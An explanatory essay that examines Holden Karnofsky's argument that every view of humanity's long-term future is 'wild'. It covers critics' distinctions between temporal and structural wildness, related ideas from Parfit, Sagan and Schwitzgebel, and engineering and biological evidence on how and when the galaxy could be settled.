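# The claim that every view of humanity's long-term future is wild

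## The claim and the doubt it answers

Holden Karnofsky, in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (2021), argued that every belief about humanity's long-run future implies that we do not live at an ordinary time. If our descendants will one day spread through the galaxy, we live close to the very start of an enormous history. Anyone who is sure that they never will must claim to know something remarkable about technology, human choices or extinction. Karnofsky calls a view "wild" if it is so extraordinary, above all in what it implies about our place in time, that we should examine it again.

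Karnofsky wrote the essay to answer a doubt. Suppose someone says that new technology in this century could let humanity, or its machines, settle the galaxy, and that people alive today may therefore shape what happens around billions of stars for billions of years. A sensible listener will think that the odds of living at such a moment are tiny, and that the odds of the speaker having delusions of grandeur are much higher. Karnofsky attributes this thought to his reader in almost those words, and adds in a footnote that it kept him skeptical of such claims for many years. When a commenter asked him to explain the suspicion, he gave two reasons. A belief in one's own importance seems more likely to come from wishful thinking and ego than from a sober look at the facts, and if something so large were happening, one would expect more people to be talking about it. He thought both suspicions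 were natural, but still concluded that we are in this suspicious-looking position.

Karnofsky came to the subject from charitable work. He co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities with good evidence behind them, and then Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy when he wrote the series, and left in 2024, according to Coefficient Giving's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*. The Berkman Klein Center's profile *Holden Karnofsky* lists him as a staff member at the AI company Anthropic, working on its policy for managing the risks of more capable models.

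Holden Karnofsky wrote the series because of his job at Open Philanthropy. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he recalls that the organisation was directing large sums of money based on the belief that this could be the most important century in history. The reasoning behind that belief was in conversations, whiteboards and loose documents that skeptics could not examine. His colleagues turned it into long technical reports, and he then wrote a series of blog posts to tie the reports together for lay readers. He was therefore advocating a conclusion he had already acted on, though he also said that he hoped to draw criticism and change his mind.

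Karnofsky published the essay on his blog, Cold Takes, on 13 July 2021 as the first argument of the series. In the outline of the collected edition, *The Most Important Century*, he divides the hypothesis into two parts. He sees a good chance that technologies developed this century will end the time in which humans as we know them are the main force in world events, and a good chance that whatever replaces them will create stable civilizations that fill the galaxy for billions of years. The opening essay argues from only two observations, that we will probably be able to spread through the galaxy eventually and that no other life form seems to have done so yet, without relying on any forecast about AI. Later posts discuss how "eventually" could become "soon", what economic history suggests about the pace of change, when the relevant AI might arrive, and what anyone should do about it.

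### Transformative AI and the starting probability

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, had already defined transformative AI, roughly, as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves much to judgment, he added a more detailed test which AI could pass in any of three ways:

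- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
- It could do, at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages in 2016.
- It could itself be the main driver of such a transition, for instance as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

None of this requires consciousness, or the full range of human abilities.

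Luke Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that, in his experience, most people who read the definition of the term imagine too small a change. The term refers to a change about as large as the one that followed the industrial revolution. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and they changed much more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. In the 2021 series, Karnofsky concentrates on AI that could automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological progress. In the interview, he suggests that with such systems, advances we would expect to take 100,000 years might take ten.

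One of those advances is galaxy-scale settlement, meaning lasting settlements of humans, their digital descendants or their machines around many of the galaxy's stars. Karnofsky pictures spacecraft that mine materials on other planets, build robots and computers there, and run on light from the local star.

The listener's doubt is a judgment of probability, and three terms help in stating it. A prior is the probability one gives a claim before considering the specific evidence for it. A posterior is the probability one gives it afterwards. The Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence: it is the number of times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if the claim is false. With probabilities written as odds, the rule is

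posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor.

Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, compares the reaction "that's too wild" to how we react when a founder says her start-up will be the next Google. Suppose, for illustration, that one start-up in 10,000 grows that large, so the prior odds are 1 to 9,999. The founder's conviction barely changes these odds because founders who fail say the same thing, which puts its Bayes factor near 1. Now suppose her early sales follow a pattern found in half of the start-ups that grow that large and in one in 200 of the rest. The Bayes factor is 0.5 divided by 0.005, or 100, so the posterior odds are 100 to 9,999. Her success is still very unlikely despite this strong evidence, with a probability of about 1%.

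The listener treats the claim about this century in the same way, giving it a low prior and putting little weight on the speaker's sincerity. One answer is to offer evidence with a large Bayes factor, which Karnofsky attempts in his later posts on AI. In the opening essay, he challenges the low prior instead. He argues that the alternatives to the claim are wild too, so the listener is wrong to assume that rejecting it returns him to a normal world.

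### The argument in five steps

The essay has no numbered premises. Karnofsky sets three views side by side. On his own view there is a good chance that AI brings the technology for galaxy-scale settlement by 2100. On the conservative view settlement will come, but only after something like 500 years, or even 100,000. On the skeptical view it will never happen. The reasoning that connects them can be set out like this:

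1. Humanity, or something descended from it, either spreads through the galaxy at some time or never does.
2. If it spreads, at any plausible speed, we are extraordinarily early in its history.
3. To be sure that it never will takes extraordinary confidence.
4. So no available belief about the long-run future is free of wildness.
5. So strangeness alone cannot defeat the claim that AI may bring the technology this century.

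Steps 2, 3 and 4 follow the text closely. Karnofsky writes that even on the 100,000-year timetable, we are among "a tiny proportion of people in an incredibly significant time period". He argues that saying "no way" to galactic settlement would require "wild" confidence about the limits of technology, long-run choices, extinction, or aliens and simulations. He also says outright that he is calling every possible belief on the topic wild.

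The other steps are reconstructions. Karnofsky never states step 1, but his three views cover all the options only if it is true, and it is hard to deny because it has the form "A or not A". The words "at any plausible speed" in step 2 generalise from the two dates he gives. Step 5 is the one that answers the listener, but Karnofsky does not put it that way in the essay. After raising the thought about delusions of grandeur, he writes only "But" before turning to the alternatives, so readers must draw the conclusion themselves. He came nearest to stating it two weeks later in the comments, where he wrote that we should not impose "an inordinate burden of proof" on someone who moves from the conservative view to his.

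There is a small gap between step 1, which is about what will happen, and step 4, which is about what people believe. We can close it by considering the probability a person gives to galaxy-scale settlement ever happening. If that probability is very near zero, the person has the confidence described in step 3. If it is intermediate, say 20%, the person accepts a one-in-five chance that we are among the first of a staggering number of people, which is still a wild view by step 2.

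Karnofsky's own *p* is not especially high. He lists reasons why settlement might never happen, including physical impossibility, lack of interest and self-destruction. He thinks their combined probability is more than 50%, but not that they are overwhelmingly likely. Step 3 is therefore aimed at people who are certain, or nearly certain, that settlement won't happen. Someone who thinks it probably won't happen agrees with him. He says he is not defending the step in depth and expects many readers, though not all, to find it intuitive. Popular versions treat the question more briefly. 80,000 Hours' *This could be the most important century* asks whether a less remarkable future is available, mentions that the full argument has caveats, and answers "not really".

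I would not put much weight on the passage from step 4 to step 5 without further work.

The options can all be strange without being equally strange, and some kinds of strangeness may be no reason for doubt, so much depends on what "wild" means. Commenters on the essay raised this point within days. Karnofsky granted that the conservative view is in a sense significantly less wild than his own, and that a reasonable person could prefer it for that reason.

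### Parfit, Sagan and the pale blue dot

Others had called our era decisive long before 2021. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history", and added that wise choices over the coming centuries would bring humanity through its time of greatest danger, after which our descendants could spread through the galaxy. In a talk at the Oxford Union in June 2015, he said it now seemed fairly likely that there are no other intelligent beings in the observable universe. If so, he said, this may be the critical period in the history of the universe, because only we could found a galaxy-wide civilization lasting billions of years, and we could also put an end to it.

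MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, collects these statements and observes that Parfit's written work contains no argument for them. In the talk, however, Parfit argues that the time before people settle other planets is the most dangerous, because until then a large asteroid or some other disaster could finish humanity. MacAskill thinks the hinge claim, as he defines it, is quite unlikely to be true. Parfit's 2015 version and Karnofsky's essay both combine the lack of any sign of other intelligent life with the idea that humanity might spread through the galaxy. Karnofsky also examines the alternatives, and so offers a reply to people who find the conclusion too grand to believe.

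In *Pale blue dot*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1994) made a similar claim about our time. He pointed out that, within a few centuries, the same technology had given a species the means to wipe itself out and the means to travel to other worlds. He put the chance that a visitor arriving on Earth at a random moment in its history would land in those centuries at less than 1 in 10 million. That is about right, since Earth is 4.5 billion years old and 450 years is one ten-millionth of its age. He concluded that "our leverage on the future is high just now."

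The book is better known for a passage in the opposite mood. On 14 February 1990, at Sagan's suggestion, the Voyager 1 spacecraft photographed Earth from about 6.4 billion kilometres away. Earth appeared as a crescent 0.12 of a pixel in size, and the picture inspired the text that the Planetary Society reprints as Sagan's *A Pale Blue Dot*. Karnofsky quotes lines from the passage, crediting Ann Druyan as well as Sagan, in which the sight of the dot challenges "the delusion that we have some privileged position in the Universe".

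Karnofsky says he is making the opposite point to Sagan's famous "pale blue dot" passage. He accepts that Earth is one tiny planet among hundreds of billions of stars, but says that those stars look empty and that a civilization from Earth has a real chance of filling them. He admits that believing this seems delusional, but says that dismissing it seems equally strange given what we observe. He disagrees with the passage more than with Sagan, who wrote in the same book that we live at an extraordinary moment, though he limited this with "for the Earth at least". Karnofsky extends the claim to the galaxy, which requires our planet to be special as well as our time.

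### Good futures and short timelines

Before he begins the argument, Karnofsky says that expansion through the galaxy would not necessarily be good, especially if it stopped other life from ever emerging. He finds it hard to be confident either way, and asks for seriousness about the stakes, without excitement or glee. The argument does not depend on the outcome being good. When a commenter asked about a galaxy run by a single AI with its own aims, Karnofsky replied that it would be just as wild to live in the century, or the 100,000 years, that produced such a galaxy.

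The argument also doesn't show that transformative AI is near. Someone can accept all five steps and still expect settlement to begin 100,000 years from now. The dates come from elsewhere in the series, where in 2021 Karnofsky gave transformative AI a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. He put the chance that this is the most important century, in one sense or another, at 15 to 30%. Our earliness does raise the starting probability that this century is the most important. Karnofsky reasons that if a galaxy-wide civilization will probably be launched in the next 1,000 centuries, each of them has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one that matters most for the launch. He considers that still about a hundred times too low. To raise 1 in 1,000 to 15 or 30%, the evidence about AI would need a Bayes factor of roughly 180 to 430.

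## What "wild" means

In his essay, Karnofsky first uses "wild" for views about our place in history, saying we should do a double take at any view on which we live at a very special moment. He later uses it for a degree of certainty, when he says the skeptical view would need "wild" confidence to rule out galaxy-scale settlement. In a footnote, he uses it for a claim about what kind of world we live in. He calls it wild to think that mind uploading (running a person's mind on a computer) is impossible, because human brains would then have to be so special that nothing digital could ever do what they do.

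Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, separated these meanings in a comment on Karnofsky's essay. "Temporal wildness" means that we live at an unusually notable time, and "structural wildness" means that the world, or humanity's path through it, is intuitively bizarre. In a footnote, he added an epistemic sense for the places where Karnofsky calls a level of confidence wild, which he took to be mostly another way of saying "irrational".

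He drew the distinction because he could not see how structural wildness helps against the suspicion that someone who claims to live at a decisive moment is fooling himself. His example, which he called silly, was quantum mechanics, the physics of atoms and particles. It is very strange and very well confirmed, but learning that it is true should not make anyone trust such a claim more. Quantum mechanics holds in every century, important or not, so it is equally likely to be true whether the claim is right or wrong. The Bayes factor is therefore 1, and the odds that the claim is right do not change. The same goes for any oddity that people would find in the world whenever they lived. An empty galaxy is different, because if anyone is ever going to fill it, we can infer that we live before that happens.

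Karnofsky replied on 29 July that he had meant the temporal sense, not the structural one. The same day he answered Peter Hartree, who had asked which of the many possible reasons for a double take he had in mind. Karnofsky wasn't sure he could fully spell it out, and said that much of the piece was about the raw intuition that "something is weird here". He then gave the two suspicions described earlier, about wishful thinking and the lack of attention.

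Both are reasons to distrust the person who holds the belief, but they apply to some temporally wild views better than others. Someone who expects settlement to begin in 100,000 years places us near the start of an enormous history but gains little personal glory from it. Karnofsky told Hartree that he wrote the essay to show that people can't escape the suspicious conclusion by assuming that transformative AI is a long way off, as some imagine they can. He is right that they still live at an exceptional time, but it is less clear that they have the same motive for believing it.

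### Two situations that would not be wild

The word "wild" would be uninformative if it applied to every belief in every conceivable world, so Karnofsky describes two situations that he "wouldn't consider so wild". In one, our species or many others have already settled most of the galaxy, and we know from history and the lack of empty stars that we are not unusually early. In the other, we have no hope of travelling through space, successfully studying our own brains or building computers, and any life we can detect on other planets is just as limited.

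The populated galaxy removes temporal wildness because its inhabitants are latecomers, though it would seem far more bizarre to us than the galaxy we see. The world without the technology removes epistemic wildness because people there can be confident, on good evidence, that they will never settle the stars. Neither situation is meant to look ordinary by our standards, which fits Karnofsky's statement that he did not have structural wildness in mind.

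The contrast also limits the "all possible views" in Karnofsky's title. He can only mean the views open to people who, like us, observe that expansion through space seems feasible and that the galaxy seems empty. He says that signs of intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy would move him a long way from his present view.

### Three hard cases

If interstellar travel is impossible, that is as true for a Roman as for someone in the year 5000, so a person can believe it without thinking that he lives at a special time. Garfinkel thought it would be "sort of 'wild'" if long-distance space travel were impossible and our solar system were also the only one ever to harbour life, but much of that strangeness comes from the claim about life. Whether the claim about travel is wild depends on how confidently someone holds it. Giving it a 40% chance is modest, but to give it 99.9%, one would have to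 know what engineers will fail to do over the next 100,000 years.

Garfinkel felt that a future in which humanity stays on Earth and dies out within a million years was wild in its own way, though much less so than one in which self-replicating robots leave Earth at close to the speed of light within thirty years. It is hard to say what makes it wild. Our species is about 300,000 years old, so if it lasts another million years, we are a little less than a quarter of the way through its history, an unremarkable position. We are much earlier if we count people instead of years. At today's rate of roughly 130 million births a year, another million years would add 130 trillion people to the 115 billion or so who have ever lived, and we would be among the first thousandth. But being early need not give us unusual influence over what follows, and Karnofsky objected to the conservative view because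 it puts us in a period that is "incredibly significant" as well as early.

A commenter writing as evelynciara told Karnofsky that some people she knew did not find extinction very wild, because species come and go on Earth all the time and humans are one more species. Karnofsky agreed that if humanity simply goes extinct before any meaningful expansion into space, the outcome "would not be particularly wild". But he would find it wild to believe that this will definitely happen, or even that it is overwhelmingly likely. His concession is important because it means that at least one possible future is not wild, even if being confident of it is.

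The last case came from Nathan Young, another commenter. He had first complained that the phrase "stable galactic civilisation" understated how strange such a future could be, since its inhabitants might live lives as far beyond our imagination as an archaeologist's life is beyond a cow's. The next day he asked, without settling the question, whether a galaxy controlled by a single misaligned AI (one whose aims conflict with ours) would be wild. Its giant structures certainly would be, he thought, but the AI's inner life might be trivial and its activity extremely repetitive if all it did was turn matter and energy into paperclips.

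Everything on Young's list concerns structural wildness, whereas Karnofsky's reply concerned time. He argued that people living in the period that produces a misaligned AI might still prevent the misalignment or affect the values that go on to fill the galaxy. A dull future, such as a galaxy full of paperclips, may well be less bizarre than a brilliant one, but it supports this argument equally well because it makes our own time no less important.

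### The argument with the senses separated

The argument uses "wild" in two senses. Step 2 is that we are extraordinarily early if humanity ever spreads through the galaxy, so "wild" describes our place in time. Step 3 is that being sure humanity never will takes extraordinary confidence, so "wild" describes the degree of certainty. Step 4 combines the two senses to conclude that every belief about the long-run future is wild, which does not follow if the word has a single meaning throughout. The skeptic who expects extinction doesn't place us at a special time, so that view isn't wild in the first sense, and someone who gives settlement a fair chance isn't overconfident, so that view isn't wild in the second.

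Structural wildness cannot fill the gap. Karnofsky says that many of the ways settlement might fail also seem wild, and his list includes hidden aliens and the possibility that we live in a simulation. Some of these are bizarre, but a bizarre reason for settlement to fail would be like quantum mechanics in Garfinkel's example, unless it also had some bearing on our place in time.

The argument can be repaired by leaving the word out:

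1. Anyone who gives galaxy-scale settlement a real chance also gives a real chance to our living at an exceptional time.
2. On present evidence, no reasonable person gives it less than a real chance.
3. So every reasonable view gives a real chance to our living at an exceptional time.

This argument is valid as long as "a real chance" means the same thing in each line. The forum commenter MichaelStJules put the probability of large-scale settlement close to 50% and said he would want a really strong argument before considering a figure as extreme as 1%. If "a real chance" means at least 10%, the conclusion is that every reasonable view gives at least a 10% chance that we live at an exceptional time, which is far higher than the infinitesimal odds the listener started with.

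Part of the conclusion survives, but there is no single sense of "wild" in which the title's claim is true of all three views. A reader can accept all three lines and still think that our time is probably nothing special. Karnofsky's own view and the conservative view both imply that we live at an extraordinary time, whereas the confident skeptic is only claiming to know more than anyone does. That charge needs evidence about technology, extinction and human choices, and pointing out that every view is strange doesn't provide it.

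### Crazyism

The day after the essay appeared, a commenter called MakoYass posted only a definition of "crazyism" beneath it. The term comes from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who had already defended a thesis about the relation between mind and matter that sounds very similar to Karnofsky's.

*The Crazyist Metaphysics of Mind* (Schwitzgebel 2014) calls a position bizarre if it is contrary to common sense, meaning that most people without special training confidently believe it is false. A position is crazy if it is bizarre and the evidence does not compel us to believe it. Relativity theory is therefore bizarre but not crazy. Crazyism about a topic is the thesis that at least one of the central truths about it is crazy. This thesis can be justified when we know that one of several bizarre theories must be true but cannot tell which.

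Schwitzgebel thinks we are in this position with the mind. Either everything is material, or people have immaterial souls as well as bodies, or there is no material world, or the truth is some compromise or rejection of these views. He argues that each option clashes with common sense once someone works out the details. He thinks materialists who accept that rabbits and strangely built aliens could be conscious should also take seriously the idea that the United States is conscious, since it too gathers information and acts to protect itself. People who believe in souls have to say which animals have them. If only humans do, then dogs feel no pain. If some other animals do too, the dividing line may have to fall between toads and frogs. He also thinks the evidence doesn't settle the matter, because experts disagree, no instrument can detect consciousness, and cosmology is too uncertain to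 rely on. He doubts that any of the four options deserves much more than 50% credence among philosophers.

A decade later, Schwitzgebel adopted the same word as Karnofsky, "wild". In a note to *The Weirdness of the World*, he explains that he now plays down "crazy" because of its negative connotations and ableist history. He uses "wild" for a bizarre position that the evidence does not compel us to believe, and "theoretical wilderness" for a topic where something wild must be true.

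Schwitzgebel's wildness combines Garfinkel's structural kind with a lack of decisive evidence, and it has no connection with living at a special time. He even suggests the interpretation of quantum mechanics as a possible wilderness, and Garfinkel uses quantum mechanics to show that this sort of strangeness doesn't change the listener's doubt. The long-run future doesn't fit Schwitzgebel's definition well in any case. On his account, every option about the mind offends common sense, including the refusal to choose. But it is doubtful that most people confidently believe humanity will never die out, and if they don't, extinction is not bizarre in his sense and the future is not a wilderness.

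The comparison is more useful for deciding what to believe when every option is strange. Schwitzgebel still gives some strange options much less credence than others. He gives almost none, for example, to the theory that people have immaterial souls for exactly seventeen minutes, starting on their eighteenth birthday. He divides belief among the serious candidates using common sense as well as science and theoretical elegance. By the same reasoning, a listener who came to find every future strange could still count the greater strangeness of Karnofsky's own view against it. Schwitzgebel also holds that we ordinarily need compelling evidence to be justified in believing something bizarre. He credits Einstein, Darwin and Copernicus with turning crazy positions into merely bizarre ones. For the claim about this century, any such change would have to come from the evidence about AI.

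## If humanity settles the galaxy, soon or slowly

Someone who distrusts the evidence about AI can still believe that humanity will settle the galaxy, and this belief seems less wild if settlement comes much later. Karnofsky rejects this in the second step of his argument, which is that we are extraordinarily early if settlement ever happens.

### The galactic timeline

His main evidence is a chart of the galaxy's history, which covers about 13.8 billion years up to the present and another 1.4 billion for expansion through the galaxy. The appearance of intelligent life, the first computers and the first space travel are at almost the same point on the chart, with a very long stretch of time on either side.

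Karnofsky got 1.4 billion years by dividing the distance to the outer edge of the Milky Way by the speed of a fast existing spacecraft. The far edge of the galaxy's disc is roughly 75,000 light years away, which implies a speed of about 16 kilometres a second, close to that of Voyager 1. He thinks 1.4 billion years is probably a massive overestimate, and published calculations mostly support him. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) cites earlier estimates of 4 million to 300 million years for probes that copy themselves as they go. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) accounts for the motions of the stars and gives about a billion years or less even for ships travelling at 30 kilometres a second, though it describes its settlement times as lower limits.

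These figures all depend on many ships travelling at once. *The Effect of Probe Dynamics on Galactic Exploration Timescales* (2012) simulates a tour of a million stars at the speeds of today's probes. Two of the three flight plans took longer than the age of the universe, and the galaxy has about 100,000 times as many stars as the simulated tour covered.

Karnofsky considers two versions of the conservative view. In the first, AI has deeper limits than he thinks, science needs many more breakthroughs, and the technology for settlement takes about 500 years to develop, roughly the time since the Scientific Revolution began. In the second, progress stagnates, today's civilizations crumble, others rise and fall, and the technology takes 100,000 years, ten times as long as civilization has existed. He replies that even then the difference from his own timeline "isn't even a pixel".

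The arithmetic bears him out:

100,000 years ÷ 15.2 billion years ≈ 0.0000066, or about 0.0007%.

On a chart 1,500 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 10 million years. A delay of 100,000 years takes up a hundredth of a pixel, and one of 500 years takes up a twenty-thousandth. The result hardly changes if expansion is much faster than Karnofsky assumed. If expansion took only 4 million years, each pixel would still cover about 9 million years, and filling the whole galaxy would take up less than half a pixel.

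How early we are depends mainly on how long the settled galaxy lasts and how many people live in it, rather than on how long it takes to fill. Karnofsky has in mind a settled galaxy that lasts tens of billions of years, but the chart stops when expansion is complete, so it understates his case.

### What the scale hides

A hundred thousand years is also 1,000 centuries, and a third of the time our species has existed. If the same 1,500-pixel chart began with the first humans and ended when the ships left, the delay would take up 375 pixels. At today's birth rate, about 13 trillion people would be born in that time, more than a hundred times as many as have ever lived. Any of them could draw Karnofsky's chart and correctly say that they lived near the start of the galaxy's settlement.

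In a footnote, Karnofsky anticipates complaints about the chart's linear axis. He says that a logarithmic axis, on which each equal step multiplies the time by ten, would look no less weird. A linear axis, he says, suits his question, which is how remarkable it is to live in the most important few years out of a large number. He suggests that the least weird-looking chart would use the logarithm of the distance from the year 2100, but that would build his conclusion into the axis.

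He is right about the ordinary logarithmic axis. Starting it at the beginning of the universe shrinks the 100,000 years even further, to about a two-thousandth of a pixel. He is also right that a linear axis suits the question of how unusual our position is. If someone picked a moment at random from the galaxy's whole history, the chance of landing in any period would be proportional to its length in years.

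But people also want to know what they can do about the future, and the natural way to answer that is to measure time from the present. Everyone's knowledge and influence fade with distance from their own time, so a Roman could have measured from his own year without claiming that it was special. On a logarithmic axis running from one year ahead to 1.4 billion years ahead, the gap between a century and 100,000 years takes up about a third of the width. So Karnofsky and the conservative nearly agree about how early we are, as the pixel shows, but they can still disagree about how much anyone alive now can affect.

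### The engineering case for expansion

To explain what expansion might require, Karnofsky refers readers to *Eternity in six hours*, by Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They ask whether humanity could send machines to every galaxy it can still reach. Using exploratory engineering, they look for designs that fit known physics and that people could plausibly build one day. They rely mainly on the assumptions that people will eventually be able to do anything that already happens in nature and that any task that can be performed can be automated.

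The first step is to choose a replicator, a machine that can land on an asteroid and build copies of itself. A detailed design from 1980 called for a 500-tonne replicator, while an acorn, which uses sunlight to grow into a tree that makes more acorns, can weigh a gram. Armstrong and Sandberg settle on 30 grams, including the AI and manipulator arms. Launchers in our solar system would accelerate the probes, so each would need to carry fuel only for stopping.

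The energy for the launches would come from a swarm of solar collectors made out of Mercury. The process starts with one square kilometre of solar panels. A tenth of the energy they collect goes to lifting material off the planet, and after five years of processing, that material becomes new collectors, which power more mining. The energy supply therefore grows exponentially, and Mercury is gone in about 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four.

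Armstrong and Sandberg calculate how long the swarm would have to run to launch all the probes. With fission rockets for braking, probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach about 116 million galaxies, and launching them would take around half an hour of the swarm's output. With fusion rockets, probes could travel at 80% of light speed and reach 762 million galaxies, and launching them would take the six hours of the paper's title. If the replicators weigh 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the fusion launches would take 11,400 years, which fits easily within the slower, conservative timetable.

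The paper names its weakest assumptions as the amount of dust between galaxies and the efficiency of the rockets. Neither matters as much for settling one galaxy, where much lower speeds will do. The mass a probe needs at launch in order to stop at its destination follows from the relativistic rocket equation:

launch mass ÷ final mass = exp(artanh(v/c) ÷ s),

where v is the probe's speed, c is the speed of light and s is the effective speed of the exhaust as a fraction of c. For the fission rocket, s is 0.0397. At half the speed of light, the ratio is about a million, so a 30-gram replicator needs a launch mass of around 31 tonnes. At a tenth of the speed of light, the ratio is only 12.5. The 30-gram replicator then needs less than 400 grams, and the 500-tonne one about 6,300 tonnes. A probe at that speed would reach the far side of the galaxy in about 750,000 years. Dust inside the galaxy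 is denser than dust between galaxies, but slower probes also hit it with less energy.

The larger uncertainty is whether anyone can build the replicator. Armstrong and Sandberg say that it is much easier to show that a machine is compatible with physics than to estimate when, how or whether anyone could make it. They expect AI and self-replicating machines to be available over the next few millennia, which supports the conservative view at least as well as Karnofsky's. Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, suspects that technology will level off well below the level such projects require. He still accepts that travel to the nearest stars may be feasible with current technology, though the trip would take on the order of 100,000 years at the speed of the New Horizons probe.

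### People are much harder to send than machines

The best-known recent case against space settlement is *A City on Mars* (2023), by Kelly and Zach Weinersmith. Foust's review describes it as a cautionary, skeptical book that finds little reason for people to live in space and many obstacles to their doing so. One obstacle is supplying food and air. Next Big Idea Club's *Answers to Every Question You've Ever Wondered About Space Settlement*, which summarises the book's case, describes Biosphere 2, a sealed 3.14-acre facility where eight people lived for two years. They were starving by the end, carbon dioxide gave them headaches, and they needed extra oxygen pumped in. A similar system for a million people on Mars might need greenhouses covering an area the size of Singapore.

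Reproduction may be a harder problem. In Scientific American's *Can We Even Have Babies in Space?*, Zach Weinersmith says that we know nothing about reproduction in space and that it would be massively unethical to start a settlement without finding out. Skran (2024), in *Critique of "A City on Mars" and Other Writings Opposing Space Settlement*, is among the settlement advocates who have disputed the book at length.

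Turyshev (2026), a researcher at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory who takes settlement seriously as a goal, gives a more detailed technical assessment in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*. It models a settlement of 1,000 people growing by 1% a year, which needs about 1.8 tonnes of new and replacement equipment per resident each year. Making that equipment locally saves freight but raises average electricity demand from 11.8 to 19.5 megawatts. Ships can leave for Mars only about every 26 months, so one missed delivery leaves 52 months between arrivals. That is longer than many medicines last. Of the 91 on the International Space Station with shelf-life records, 54 had a maximum labelled life of three years or less.

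The biology is less certain than the engineering. Turyshev discusses an experiment in which female mice spent 42 days in space and became pregnant after they returned. Their daughters had fewer litters and fewer pups, and the mice's granddaughters still had reduced egg reserves. Researchers haven't yet separated the effects of weightlessness from those of radiation and the stress of launch and return, and nobody has shown that mammals can complete a life cycle in Martian gravity. Turyshev considers settlements supplied from Earth a credible goal, but says the completion of one that could carry on without Earth "cannot yet be dated".

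This is strong evidence against an independent city on Mars within a few decades. It is much weaker evidence against settlement within 100,000 years, because nearly all of it concerns unsolved problems, and research could solve many of them. Zach Weinersmith says some of the obstacles may be unsolvable, but they are obstacles to keeping human bodies alive, and galaxy-scale settlement in Karnofsky's sense includes digital people and machines.

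Sending machines would also take less energy than sending people. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) estimates that moving 10 billion people to another star at a tenth of the speed of light, with about 1,000 tonnes of ship per person, would take about 10³¹ joules. Armstrong and Sandberg's fission probes would need about 10²⁹ joules to reach more than 100 million galaxies. Carrying one passenger would take about as much energy as launching two of those probes.

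Uncrewed missions must also keep their equipment working and powered for generations, as *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) points out. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that self-replicating probes would accumulate copying errors until they broke down, so each civilization's probes would stay within a small sphere around it. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) disagrees, arguing that a probe can preserve its instructions intact from one generation to the next, and puts large self-replicating probes within humanity's immediate capacities. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan also limits the generations between stars to two or three. Each arriving replicator would still have to multiply enormously before it could build something like a swarm of collectors, so the plan depends on very accurate copying. Machines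 can already check a digital copy against the original, so the breakdown Kowald describes looks avoidable, but nobody has built a machine that copies itself from raw rock.

Karnofsky's claim that we are among the first "out of a staggering number of persons who will ever exist" requires the galaxy's inhabitants to be persons, whether biological or digital. If unconscious machines fill the galaxy instead, we still live just before an enormous change in it, but we might not be early among persons. Karnofsky acknowledges that expansion would be harder if nothing like mind uploading ever becomes possible.

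### One civilization or many

Karnofsky thinks that choices made before expansion could determine which values prevail across the galaxy for billions of years. In his example, the designers of a virtual environment for digital people could make it reset whenever the society inside started to change in some forbidden way, and so could keep a particular religion or ruler in place forever.

Karnofsky's essay also appeared on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, where a commenter doubted that a stable galaxy-wide civilization was likely. Societies on Earth have become more unified as travel and communication became faster, but a message takes over four years to reach even the nearest star system and about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. The commenter therefore expected societies to become less unified as they spread through the galaxy. A totalitarian government might keep one civilization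 stable, but it would slow growth and technology, as in North Korea, and freer rivals would overtake it. If one group can expand at 0.3 times the speed of light and the next fastest at 0.2, the faster group's descendants will dominate the galaxy and then split into many civilizations. The outcome would depend more on this competition and less on how the expansion began, which would make our time "less crucial (though perhaps still wild)".

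A head start would help a slower group little. Suppose a group travelling at 0.2 times the speed of light leaves T years before a group travelling at 0.3 times the speed of light, from the same place. The slower group reaches a star d light years away after d/0.2 years, while the faster group arrives after T + d/0.3 years. The slower group gets there first only if d is less than 0.6T. With a lead of 1,000 years, it would be first to stars within 600 light years, and it would need a lead of 125,000 years to be first to the far side of the galaxy.

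The calculation changes if the first group leaves at close to the speed of light, because later groups can then barely go faster. Much depends on whether expansion begins before or after technology matures. In Karnofsky's scenario, a burst of progress comes before expansion, whereas the commenter assumed that some groups at the frontier would still be finding ways to go faster. The commenter also saw a large uncertainty in whether someone would achieve perfect totalitarian control before expansion begins.

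Armstrong and Sandberg had already answered a related argument by the economist Robin Hanson, who thought that a species spreading from star to star would evolve towards rapid, wasteful expansion. They replied that this requires many generations of colonies, each founding the next. If the home civilization sends probes directly to distant targets, there may be only two steps between it and its remotest descendants, and far less time for selection. Their reply is good, but it covers only the period of expansion. Once the settlers have arrived, they have billions of years to change, and the founders cannot supervise them.

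Distance can also make the period before departure more important. One suggestion in an 80,000 Hours interview about Sandberg's work is that people will eventually be so dispersed that "you can't coordinate", so we might want to settle beforehand some things that should hold for all our descendants. Such an agreement would last only if later generations kept to it or machines enforced it, and a commenter doubted that either would happen.

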